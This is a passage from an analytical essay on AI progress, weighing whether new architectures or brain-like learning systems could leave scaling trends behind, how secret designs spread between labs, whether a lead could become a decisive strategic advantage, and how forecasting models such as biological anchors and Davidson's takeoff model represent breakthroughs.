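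Serving the model widely can take longest if the new design needs hardware that few data centers have. Nesov predicted that OpenAI would have to keep the relatively small GPT-5 as its main model until it and Microsoft had installed enough of Nvidia's newer systems, because the older ones couldn't serve a larger model to so many people. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. But a developer can use a model internally long before it has enough chips to serve the public, so this delay affects the economy more than it affects AI research.

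### Which delays AI agents shorten

AI agents are already useful for writing chip-level code and retuning, as AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's AutoResearch showed. Both systems worked on existing transformers, where an automatic score measured whether a change helped. Changes to an unfamiliar architecture could be scored the same way, and there would probably be more easy improvements to find.

The evidence from inside the labs is broader but harder to check. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the recent speedup in capabilities at 1.3 to 3 times and tentatively attributes most of it to AI research assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents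 that speed up research but perform unevenly.

Agents do much less to shorten a training run once it has started, and they can't provide a data center that hasn't been built. Suppose a new design needs six months of trials, coding, tuning and post-training, plus three months for the main run. If agents double the speed of everything except the main run, the total falls from nine months to six. If they make that other work ten times as fast, the total is still 3.6 months.

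During that time, other researchers keep improving transformers. If their software progress is threefold a year and none of it carries over to the new design, a tenfold lead shrinks to about 4.4-fold after nine months. Assuming that none carries over is pessimistic, because better data would probably help both designs. But agents can also speed up work on transformers. If they fit two years of transformer progress into one, for a ninefold gain, and cut the new design's delay to six months, the tenfold lead shrinks to 3.3-fold by the time the model is ready.

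## Whether a different kind of learning system could leave the trend behind

Scaling curves for language models are of little use for predicting the progress of a system that learns in some other way. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects an algorithm more like the brain's to get there suddenly, with very little compute, after years of looking unimportant.

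Researchers compare a new transformer with an old one on a task both can do, usually predicting text. Byrnes's system might predict text badly and still be able to found and run a company. If he is right that no transformer could ever match it, its compute-equivalent gain has no finite value and cannot sensibly be converted into years of progress.

### The brain as proof that the algorithm exists

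Byrnes starts from the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm that begins with random connections. Its design has to be simple enough for the genome to encode, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet with essentially one brain design, people invented farming, computers and rockets, which nothing on the African savanna had prepared them for.

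Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and simulations based on those theories solve only toy problems. Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered. He concedes that enormously profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he cites a few inventions that seem to have come late for no good reason, such as Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases.

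Several readers doubted that the cortex holds such a secret. One, who had modeled other parts of the brain, thought the cortex did roughly the same kind of thing as a transformer, so AGI would probably be a language model with some extra parts. Another pointed out that several rival architectures, including xLSTM and Mamba, match the transformer without substantially beating it, which suggests they all share a bottleneck. A third replied that the bottleneck might come from the whole approach these architectures share. That seems right, because they all learn by predicting text, and their similar results can't show how well a system that learns differently would do.

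### From unimpressive to superhuman

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a brain-like system to human level. He expects the training to need less than a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22. Grok 4 took about 25,000 times that smaller amount. Ten H100 chips running at full speed could perform 2 × 10^22 operations in 23 days, which is close to his estimate of a couple of weeks for a realistic training run.

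He also expects the system to learn without imitation. In his view, language models get almost all their power from copying human text, which makes them useful quickly but keeps them from going far beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Children who grow up without a grammatical language to copy can create one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did.

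Byrnes thinks the research will stay obscure because a system that can't copy people has to learn a great deal before it can do anything a language model can't. Until then, he expects it to attract little money or attention. He compares it to probabilistic programming, which wins on a few benchmarks but which most people ignore.

He argues that by the time the system does impressive work, most of the hard problems have been solved, because anything that could keep it from superintelligence would also have kept it from ordinary competence. He estimates that going from impressive work to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and zero to two years of calendar time. A single training run might even pass both ordinary competence and superintelligence within a week. AI 2027, a well-known scenario based on language models, puts the same research at millions of person-years.

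Once a system reaches human level, developers could add neurons, run it faster, or make copies that pool what they learn. Christiano would probably reply that developers would use these advantages earlier, to make up for a system's other weaknesses. Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle let the system do impressive things but kept it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. He adds that researchers who get stuck on details will have 100,000 neuroscience papers to consult.

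### Why Byrnes thinks methods mature quickly

Byrnes finds some support for this in the history of language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* contrasts two views of machine learning. In one, researchers quickly get close to the best a method can do with the available data and hardware. In the other, a method has a long tail of possible improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together multiply its efficiency many times.

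Byrnes estimates that the core algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, which fits the first picture better. If he is right, most of the remaining progress came from data and compute. A brain-like system would need no large body of human text, and its experiments would be small and fast, so he sees little that could slow its development once the main idea worked.

Byrnes associates the first picture with Christiano, who infers from it that large gains rarely go unnoticed. Byrnes draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it, that a new method will mature fast. Both can be right about existing methods, because Byrnes makes an exception for paradigm shifts, in which researchers do something different instead of doing the same thing more efficiently.

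Byrnes calls his accounting "a big 'if'" and doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence. The core algorithm may have been close to its ceiling by 2018, but language models still took years to become widely useful because developers had to collect data and build data centers. The history therefore supports a fast transition only if the new system needs little data and few data centers.

### How much less data people need

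The best evidence that a better learning algorithm exists is that people learn from far less data than AI models do. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is 50,000 times as much text as a person gets at 10 trillion tokens, and a million times as much at 200 trillion.

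Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, also compares how people and AI systems learn to drive. A teenager learns in about 20 hours. Even counting the previous 16 years of physical experience as training, he estimates that the teenager uses a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the data that Waymo and Tesla have needed.

Evolution had a very long time to train the brain and could have found a good way of learning, but the genome is too small for stored knowledge to explain the difference. Patel gives its size as 3 gigabytes (it is under 1 if each DNA letter takes two bits), while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. The senses add far more data than words do, perhaps tens or hundreds of billions of tokens' worth by adulthood, but people who are blind or deaf from birth miss much of that and are no less intelligent.

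Larger models learn more from each word, so Patel also checks whether size could close the gap. In DeepMind's Chinchilla study, the loss above the floor is the sum of a term that shrinks with model size and a term that shrinks with data:

L = E + A × N^(−0.34) + B × D^(−0.28)

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When a developer divides compute optimally between the two, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total loss. That would cut the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. The formula is only a fit to models of ordinary size, but it would have to be badly wrong for the true reduction to be a factor of thousands.

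Ilya Sutskever reached a similar conclusion in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He said evolution may have given people a head start in vision and movement. But he argued that mathematics and programming are too recent for that, so people's skill at learning them suggests that the brain has a better learning method than today's models. He compared these models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but will probably have a worse career than a talented classmate who practiced for 100 hours.

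Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said an age of research had returned. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. Three days later, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that something important would still be missing. Finding a system that learns as well as a person may not take the largest computers, since AlexNet needed two graphics chips and the transformer paper's experiments used at most 64. Sutskever has declined to describe his own ideas, so nobody outside his company can judge them.

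Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, wants to replace language models with world models, which learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions. In an October 2026 talk in Seoul, reported in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, and that most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. Like Patel, he cited teenagers learning to drive.

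LeCun's argument is about which direction research should take, and it doesn't imply that a new kind of system would arrive suddenly. He and Sutskever have both founded companies to build the alternative, so they have a financial interest in it being necessary.

The data gap is strong evidence that a much better way of learning is possible, but a system that needs less data might not need less compute. Such a system might learn from 200 million words using 10^26 FLOP, or 5 × 10^17 operations per word. It would need as little data as a person but would still need one of the world's largest data centers.

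### Inferring compute from the brain

Byrnes bases his compute estimate on his views on which calculations the brain performs. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader put a human lifetime of brain activity at perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 15 times Byrnes's figure for training. That much compute cost roughly $200,000 in 2025, and the reader expected it to cost $30,000 by 2030. This led the reader to expect AGI somewhat sooner, but they still gave it only about a 20 percent chance of arriving within a decade if progress on language models stalled.

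OpenAI used about the same amount of compute to train GPT-3 in 2020. If a human lifetime is the right comparison, developers have had enough compute for at least six years but lack the algorithm.

The human brain may be a poor guide to how much computing a new learning system would need. Sutskever thinks neurons might do more computing than people assume, which would make human-like learning harder to reproduce. One of Byrnes's readers asked why the requirement should be close to the computation in one human lifetime rather than the far larger amount that evolution performed. Another argued that moving data limits a brain simulation more than arithmetic does, and quoted an estimate that matching one brain would take 5,000 graphics chips. That reader got the estimate from a chatbot and hadn't checked it.

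### Weak versions, hybrids and money

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the most detailed case against Byrnes's view. He expects weak versions of the new system to appear first and developers to combine them with language models. The gains would then add to the existing trend in steps, though the trend might steepen. He also argues that a simple core idea doesn't guarantee fast progress. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how language models work, yet the models took many years to develop.

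He also doubts that a brain-like system would have to do without imitation. People learn from other people, and a modified brain-like algorithm could probably use 10^26 FLOP of training on the best human data to become useful earlier. Byrnes replies that this kind of imitation would get in the way. A person who hears something they don't understand might ask what it means, whereas a language model in training learns to repeat it. He expects that a system that relied on copying would be no better than a language model.

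They also disagree about how long it takes to pass through the human range. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in compute moved AlphaZero up by two to four standard deviations among human Go players. At that rate, going from a skilled player (two standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would take about 30 to 300 times as much compute. He expects smaller returns for AI that matches top human experts, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held throughout, the same improvement would take about 40,000 times as much compute.

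Even 40,000 times might be available at once. Colossus 2 has 150,000 times as many chips as Byrnes's ten H100s. If ten chips were enough to reach human level, and if developers could spread the training across many more, they could go far beyond human level in an existing data center. But Greenblatt expects the first capable version to need a much bigger cluster. He thinks somebody will use such a cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and that this will happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Progress would then depend on better algorithms or more chips. So Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about speed largely because they disagree about how much compute the first good version will need.

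Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that, under this analogy, language models would first automate much of human work, and a new system would then surpass the best people over a year or two, using vast computing resources. That would be a large jump, but very different from a small group surprising an unprepared world.

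The search for alternatives is also now prominent and well funded. Sutskever's company has raised $3 billion, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun left Meta to build world models at his startup, AMI. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes a researcher who felt he was reaching a dead end after more than seven years of studying language models. The decisive idea could still come from someone unknown, but with this much money going into the search for a successor, a promising toy model is more likely to attract a large budget early, as Greenblatt expects.

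### What evolution built in steps

Another reader disagreed with Byrnes, arguing that evolution makes small changes and keeps those that help, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. If the algorithm combines 20 separate innovations, researchers could find a few of them, build an expensive or mediocre AGI, and need a long time to find the rest. The reader granted that one innovation might still account for most of the value.

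Other readers doubted that researchers would find the parts in the order evolution did. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is added. Rat brains might already contain every important design idea, in which case most later evolution solved practical problems, such as supplying a larger brain with oxygen, that a programmer could avoid by changing one number and buying more chips.

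Byrnes replied that steady improvement in brains doesn't contradict him, since his claim only covers what happens after the system first does something impressive. This is a fair answer, because evolution could have taken many steps that were useful to animals but that nobody would pay for in an AI. A mouse's brain is very useful to a mouse, but software with a mouse's abilities couldn't compete with a language model at office work.

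### The record of 2026

Byrnes's case depends on language models falling short, and some of his expectations for them now look wrong. In 2025 he gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem nobody had solved despite a million-dollar prize. One of his readers, who works with mathematics, complained that year that OpenAI's o3 failed in more than 95 percent of its attempts to prove anything nontrivial. Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude in November 2026.

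The proof also went beyond existing human knowledge, which Byrnes had described as a ceiling. Another reader had questioned this ceiling in 2025, arguing that reinforcement learning could take models past it wherever a program can check the answer. Byrnes could reply that reinforcement learning isn't imitation, but he had also predicted that reinforcement learning wouldn't be enough for superintelligence. He expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine or a programming library. That expectation is hard to reconcile with METR's tentative finding that AI assistance caused most of a recent speedup at Anthropic.

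Language models have also become better at learning unfamiliar tasks without retraining. Their rapid gains on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 came partly from software that preserved a model's earlier reasoning. This is consistent with the forum essay *Prosaic Continual Learning*, which argues that a long context and a good memory can replace changes to a model's parameters for most practical purposes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that methods for updating the parameters during use may also be closer than people assume.

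In comments on his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes says that any continual learning would come from the code that keeps retraining the model, not from imitation. It is therefore unclear whether a language model that retrained itself every night would be evidence for or against his claim.

Patel adds that companies may not need human-like learning to automate much office work. Training a model is far more wasteful than teaching a person, but a company can spread the cost over billions of uses. The leading labs hope that automated researchers will then solve the data problem. If that happens, a new paradigm could still cause a jump in capability, but language models would already have changed the world by then.

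### Evidence that would decide it

Byrnes offers a clear test of his main premise by predicting that no language model will ever found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If one did, little reason would remain to think that AGI needs a new paradigm. If models with far more compute kept proving theorems but still failed at long, open-ended projects, his premise would look much stronger. So far, METR has found that models remain weaker at tasks that depend on judgment.

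His claims about compute and speed need different evidence. The most persuasive evidence would be a system that trained from scratch on a few chips, without huge amounts of human text, and learned a language or a trade from about as much experience as a child gets. Greenblatt's view would be better supported if the first brain-like systems needed enormous clusters, worked best combined with language models, and took several years to become cheap. A steady fall in the data models need to learn a new programming language would also support gradual progress.

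The absence of impressive brain-like systems is very weak evidence about whether a breakthrough is coming. Byrnes expects no such systems until two years or less before superintelligence, and people who think no such breakthrough is coming also expect to see none. In 2025 he guessed that the new paradigm would probably take 5 to 25 years, so its failure to appear would not count heavily against his view until about 2050.

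## Whether a secret architecture could give one developer a lasting lead

A developer that found a much better architecture might well keep it secret. The secret's value would depend on how far behind it put rivals and how long they stayed behind.

Suppose a company finds a design with a hundredfold compute-equivalent gain. Its rivals have just as much compute, and everyone's effective compute otherwise grows fifteenfold a year. The rivals need about 1.7 years to match the first model the company builds with the design, but by then the company has made equal progress and is still 1.7 years ahead. The lead stays that size until the rivals get the design, find an equivalent or obtain far more compute. If they learn the design after six months and need another nine months to test it and train a model, the lead lasts 15 months.

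A small gain in efficiency wouldn't give a developer a lasting lead even if it stayed secret, because a rival can cancel a twofold gain by doubling the compute in its next training run. Even a large gain may not put a small developer ahead. A startup with 10,000 H100s has 1/170 of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, so it would still be behind after a hundredfold gain if OpenAI used all its chips for one run.

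### How a design gets out

The simplest way for a design to spread is for its inventors to publish it. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online comment, lists methods that the Chinese developers of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 have published. For example, DeepSeek-V3 chooses eight of 256 specialized experts for each token and adds one expert that all tokens share. The comment also lists ways to spread work evenly among the experts and to compress what the model stores about earlier text. A company that uses the same methods in secret loses its advantage over everyone who reads about them.

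Researchers also carry knowledge from one employer to another. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Gurman and Wagner (2025), in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*, reported four such moves at once. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported that three founding members of the startup Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI in January 2026. People who leave can't legally take code or documents, but they remember which ideas failed. A rival that learned only that an unusual design works at large scale would know where to focus its experiments.

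The most relevant move so far is Noam Shazeer's departure from Google for OpenAI, which he announced on June 17, 2026 (Dey and Cai, 2026, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*). Shazeer is one of the eight inventors of the transformer and a pioneer of mixture-of-experts models. *Transformer先驱离开谷歌加入OpenAI，奥尔特曼：等了10年* (Yicai, 2026) adds that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, named him the new head of architecture research. At Google, Shazeer was a vice president of engineering and one of the leaders of the Gemini models. He had led pretraining for the company's newest generation of models, so he must know a good deal about its unpublished methods.

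Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) explains that the most sought-after researchers offer more than the knowledge in papers and code because they know which ideas are worth pursuing and have run enormous experiments. ifeng's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) says this experience matters because techniques that work separately may not work together. At the largest scale there is often only one run to learn from, so researchers have to judge which changes helped and which did harm. A rival that had the design but nobody with this experience would take longer to use it.

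Rivals can also arrive at the same design independently, because they read the same papers and face the same problems. According to ifeng, *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, a paper published by Google DeepMind researchers, argues that transformers are good at looking back over a text but poor at keeping track of a changing situation. If Google found a solution and kept it secret, its rivals would still know which problem to work on. AI agents that search for designs might make independent discovery more common, since agents at different companies would start from much the same literature.

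A product's speed gives outsiders some clues about its design. Someone who timed a model's answers after 1,000 words and again after 100,000 could reasonably guess whether it used ordinary attention, which slows down on long texts, or a fixed-size memory. Price is a weaker clue, because the developer might be selling at a loss or using better chips. Outsiders could not learn how to train the model from either its speed or its price.

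Spies could steal an architecture more easily than a finished model, because a few pages may be enough to describe a design. Theft is a real threat. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing hundreds of files about the company's AI data centers.

A follower can copy a model's behavior without knowing its architecture through distillation, which means training its own model, of any architecture, on the other model's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. However, Epoch AI notes that distillation only reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities. It doesn't raise the level that a developer's largest training run can attain. A follower that relied on distillation would therefore stay behind and have to repeat the process after every new release.

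### Three methods that spread

Google published the transformer in June 2017, so its spread is poor evidence about how well companies keep secrets. But Google's experience does show that a company can fail to exploit an architecture it invented. OpenAI released its first GPT model a year after the transformer was published. Google had a chatbot called Meena by 2020, and according to ifeng, Shazeer predicted in an internal memo that chatbots like it could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. Executives refused to release Meena, citing safety and fairness concerns.

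Google invented the transformer, but it needed three years to recover after OpenAI used the architecture to build ChatGPT, which launched in November 2022. Shazeer had left Google in 2021 to help found the chatbot company Character.AI. Google brought him back in August 2024 through a $2.7 billion deal with the company (Quartz, 2026). Yicai describes Gemini 3, released in November 2025, as the model with which Google overtook OpenAI. Within months, OpenAI seemed to have recovered its position with GPT-5.5.

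Mixture-of-experts designs were public even earlier. Shazeer and other Google researchers described one for LSTMs in January 2017. OpenAI reportedly used the idea in GPT-4, released in March 2023, but has never confirmed this. The French company Mistral released a mixture-of-experts transformer, Mixtral, in December 2023. If the reports about GPT-4 are right, a much smaller company had a working version nine months after OpenAI released one, although Mixtral was weaker than GPT-4. The basic idea had been public for six years when GPT-4 came out, so OpenAI's secret can only have been how to make it work well at a large scale.

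OpenAI tried to protect its first reasoning model, o1, by hiding the model's full reasoning from users when it released a preview in September 2024. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and published its method. R1 came close to o1 in mathematics and programming.

Epoch AI finds DeepSeek's result less mysterious if software efficiency improves several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek also used distillation. Epoch's best guess is tenfold a year, which would cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about 2.2 in four months.

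The advance behind o1 was a training method, not an architecture. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, and that 18 months of gains came entirely from post-training and reinforcement learning. Competitors could apply the same method to base models they already had. Copying an architecture would usually require them to train a new base model from scratch, which would probably take longer than four months.

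Catching up can also take much longer, even when the method is public. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* judged that Google's reasoning models still had not caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, 17 months after DeepSeek published its method. Google had plenty of chips and excellent researchers, and the basic idea was no longer secret, so the delay must have had another cause. Details of training, data and product decisions are all possible causes.

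### What private methods explain

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, offer a broader measure of how quickly capabilities spread. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. An open model can match a closed one without using the same methods, so this gap does not measure how quickly methods spread.

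Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of private methods from that of compute. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted an equation of the form

log(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b × log C + period + developer + remainder

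Here y is the model's score and C is its training compute. The period term captures improvements that all developers share. The developer term captures how much higher one company's models consistently score than others from the same period with the same compute. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the left side, enough to raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

Mertens and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 14 to 34 percent of the variation in scores, depending on which models they included. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft used it 60.5 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same developer. After adjusting for release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

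Private methods mattered much less for the strongest models. Compute accounted for 77 percent of the performance of the best model in the first period, a version of Meta's Llama 2. By the last period, when GPT-4.5 was the best model, that share was 88 percent. Training compute for the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold between those periods, while shared improvements in method were worth a factor of 7.5. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

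The developer term doesn't isolate architecture, because it also includes private datasets, fine-tuning and the use of larger models as teachers. Data probably explains much of Microsoft's high figure. Epoch AI cites the company's Phi models as a good example of how synthetic data (text that other models generate) can improve a small model.

The equation could also miss a secret that would cause a jump. It gives each company one fixed advantage for the whole period, so the effect of a breakthrough in a single model would mostly go into the remainder. If a private architecture made a very large training run possible, the equation would attribute the gain to compute. The results are good evidence that no company had a large, constant advantage at the frontier up to March 2025, but weak evidence about what a new discovery would do.

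### Data, or no large secret yet

Patel infers that data, not hidden architecture, is the main driver of progress, because developers catch up with one another so quickly. Data spreads easily because rival companies can buy it from the same suppliers. One of these, Surge AI, has had more than $1 billion in revenue, according to Epoch AI.

Other evidence supports Patel's view. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the researcher Beren Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2 with a practically identical architecture and training setup. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI employee who had trained many generative models and found that nearly all models trained on the same dataset produce much the same results, given enough parameters and training time. The employee concluded that the dataset determines how a model behaves, and that architecture only affects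 how efficiently the model learns that behavior. Even if that is right, a new architecture could still provide a hundredfold compute-equivalent gain, because that is a gain in efficiency.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* supports the same conclusion, since it found larger gains from better data than from better model recipes. But it compared only published recipes, so it can't show whether any developer had a better one in private. It also found that data and recipes contributed almost independently, with the sum of their separate effects explaining 88 percent of the variation in scores. If this also holds for a new architecture, a rival that obtained the design could benefit without the inventor's data.

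Another possible explanation for rivals catching up quickly is that no developer has yet had a large architectural secret. Rivals would then have needed to match only one another's data, compute and training methods. The time they took would be weak evidence of how long they would need to match something like the transformer if its inventor had kept it secret. Millidge's comparison fits this explanation too, because we can't learn what a very different architecture would add by comparing two models with nearly the same one.

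Both explanations may be correct. Data could have driven most recent progress because nobody had found a much better architecture. Past catch-up times are therefore a weak guide to how long such an architecture would stay secret. Staff turnover is better evidence, because people who change jobs can take any kind of secret with them. A large training run involves many people, and a company would find it hard to retain them all for years. A small team running a brain-like system on ten chips, as Byrnes imagines, might keep the secret longer.

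### How a lead could last longer

Companies now share less than Google did in 2017. The Information reported in June 2026 that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was encouraging academics to publish more openly in response to frontier AI companies publishing less. Companies' secrecy closes the easiest route by which a design spreads and slows independent discovery, because outsiders have fewer recent results to build on. But a company's silence is not evidence that it has a secret worth protecting, since a startup with no better ideas than its rivals has just as much reason to keep that from investors.

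Scale-dependent gains would also favor an inventor with more compute than anyone else. In the earlier example, the gain reached a hundredfold at 10^24 FLOP. A rival with a hundredth of that compute would gain only 40-fold from the same design, so even after copying it, the rival would be further behind than before the invention. If a small inventor's design reached a company with a hundred times as much compute, the company would gain more from it than the inventor did.

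A developer could also use a temporary lead to speed up its own research. Suppose its new model lets it do research at twice its rivals' pace during a nine-month lead. It would make 18 months of ordinary progress while they made nine. When they matched the architecture, they would still be nine months behind in everything else. That gap would be less than three months if the developer worked 1.3 times as fast as its rivals, and 18 months if it worked three times as fast. Those multiples are the low and high ends of METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speedup, which compares Anthropic with its own past rather than with its rivals. If all the leading companies have similar research agents, the lead grows only to the extent that the developer's agents speed up research more than its rivals' agents do.

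Agents working alone were not yet a cheap replacement for researchers in the summer of 2026. METR (2026) compared them with people at improving NanoGPT, the small model used in the training speedrun. Each further 1 percent improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labor. After spending more than $10,000 on preliminary agent runs, METR put what it called the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people give better results for the money, between zero and $3,000. A developer with such agents could not have turned a lead into much faster research simply by spending more on them, although agents may be more useful when they work with people.

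It is uncertain whether better agents would make research accelerate continuously. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says data shortages would probably slow this acceleration but are unlikely to stop it. Epoch AI thinks the need for more training compute would probably constrain it strongly.

### How long a decisive lead would have to be

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the most extreme outcome a "decisive strategic advantage". This is a lead in technology and other resources that would let its holder dominate the world completely.

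According to Bostrom, the lead a developer needs depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. If that transition takes days or weeks, a developer a few months ahead could complete it before anyone else started. If it takes decades, several developers would probably go through it at the same time. A transition lasting months or a few years could have either outcome, since followers in past technology races have typically been a few months to a few years behind.

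A four-month lead, like the gap between o1 and R1, would outlast Byrnes's fastest scenario, which takes a week or less, but not his slowest, which takes two years. Shulman expects an intelligence explosion to take less than a year, so the 15-month lead in the example above might outlast it. But an architecture that put one company 15 months ahead today would give it no decisive advantage if rivals copied the design before anyone built human-level AI.

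A long lead also matters only if the developer is able and willing to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. It did not come to dominate the world in that time, partly because it had few bombs at first and partly because its leaders were unwilling to use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

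## How forecasting models represent an architectural breakthrough

Whether a 15-month lead would be decisive depends on how fast AI develops, and quantitative forecasts provide the most detailed estimates of that speed. Four of the five best-known forecasts treat software progress as a smooth curve, with new architectures as just one of the things that keep it rising. The fifth, AI 2027, adds a breakthrough by hand as an event in a story.

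| Forecast | How software improves | Where a new architecture could enter | Sudden jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | At a steady rate | Faster rate or lower compute requirement | None |
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | With research effort | Smaller gap between partial and full automation | In investment only |
| GATE (2025) | With research spending, up to a ceiling | Same gap, or higher returns to research | None |
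| AI 2027 (2025) | Through events in a story | A named invention | Written in by hand |
| AI Futures Model (2025–26) | With research effort | Different parameter values | None |

### Biological anchors and Davidson's model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" forecasts when AI will change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra treated compute as the key bottleneck, according to Epoch AI. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system by comparing the system with the brain, then estimated when developers could afford that much. Her median estimate of the compute required was 10^35 FLOP, with an uncertainty of about ten orders of magnitude, according to Astral Codex Ten.

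Better software lowers this requirement at a steady rate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes the evidence Cotra used. One source was the 16-month doubling time that Shulman also cited, which rests on six image-recognition networks. The best network of 2019 matched AlexNet's 2012 performance with 44 times less training compute. The other source was software for linear programming, a kind of optimization problem. Its running time on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Cotra expected slower progress toward transformative AI, partly because researchers could tune their methods directly for these narrow tests.

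The image-recognition figure averages over several changes of network design, and six data points in seven years are too few to show whether the gains came in steps. Cotra's calculation could include a future architecture as a faster rate or a lower requirement, but not as an event with a date. Her original median was around 2050. According to Epoch AI, Scott Alexander thinks this may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated software progress. An error in the average rate can therefore distort a forecast as much as leaving out a breakthrough.

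Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Software progress depends on how much research people and machines do, and each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. In one of his examples, 20,000 researchers double software efficiency every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. By the time AI reaches human level, a doubling might take a hundred times as much work, or four million researcher-years. But a developer with enough compute to train such an AI could run about 100 million copies of it, which would finish that doubling within about a month.

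The model has 16 main parameters and 50 others. Davidson ran it many times, drawing a new value for each parameter every time, which produced a wide range of dates. The model contains one discontinuity, a "wakeup" after which investors spend far more on AI, but this is a jump in spending, not in methods.

Someone who expects a breakthrough can approximate it by assuming a smaller value for Davidson's FLOP gap, the difference in effective compute between AI that could do 20 percent of jobs and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's estimates range from one to nine orders of magnitude, with most of the weight around four. If the gap is one order of magnitude, a tenfold gain in effective compute would close it.

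Davidson also asked whether a new technique could, within a few months, make AI improve orders of magnitude faster. He imagined evolution selecting animals only for speed, producing cheetahs and falcons and then, by a fluke, humans, who were slow but went on to build rockets. He judged that a history like this would be two to three times as likely if such techniques exist, which would raise a 10 percent probability that they exist to between 18 and 25 percent. He called the update relatively small, and the model doesn't represent the possibility. Astral Codex Ten adds that a narrow FLOP gap is an odd stand-in for a new paradigm, which could arrive at any level of compute and might need less of it.

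### GATE

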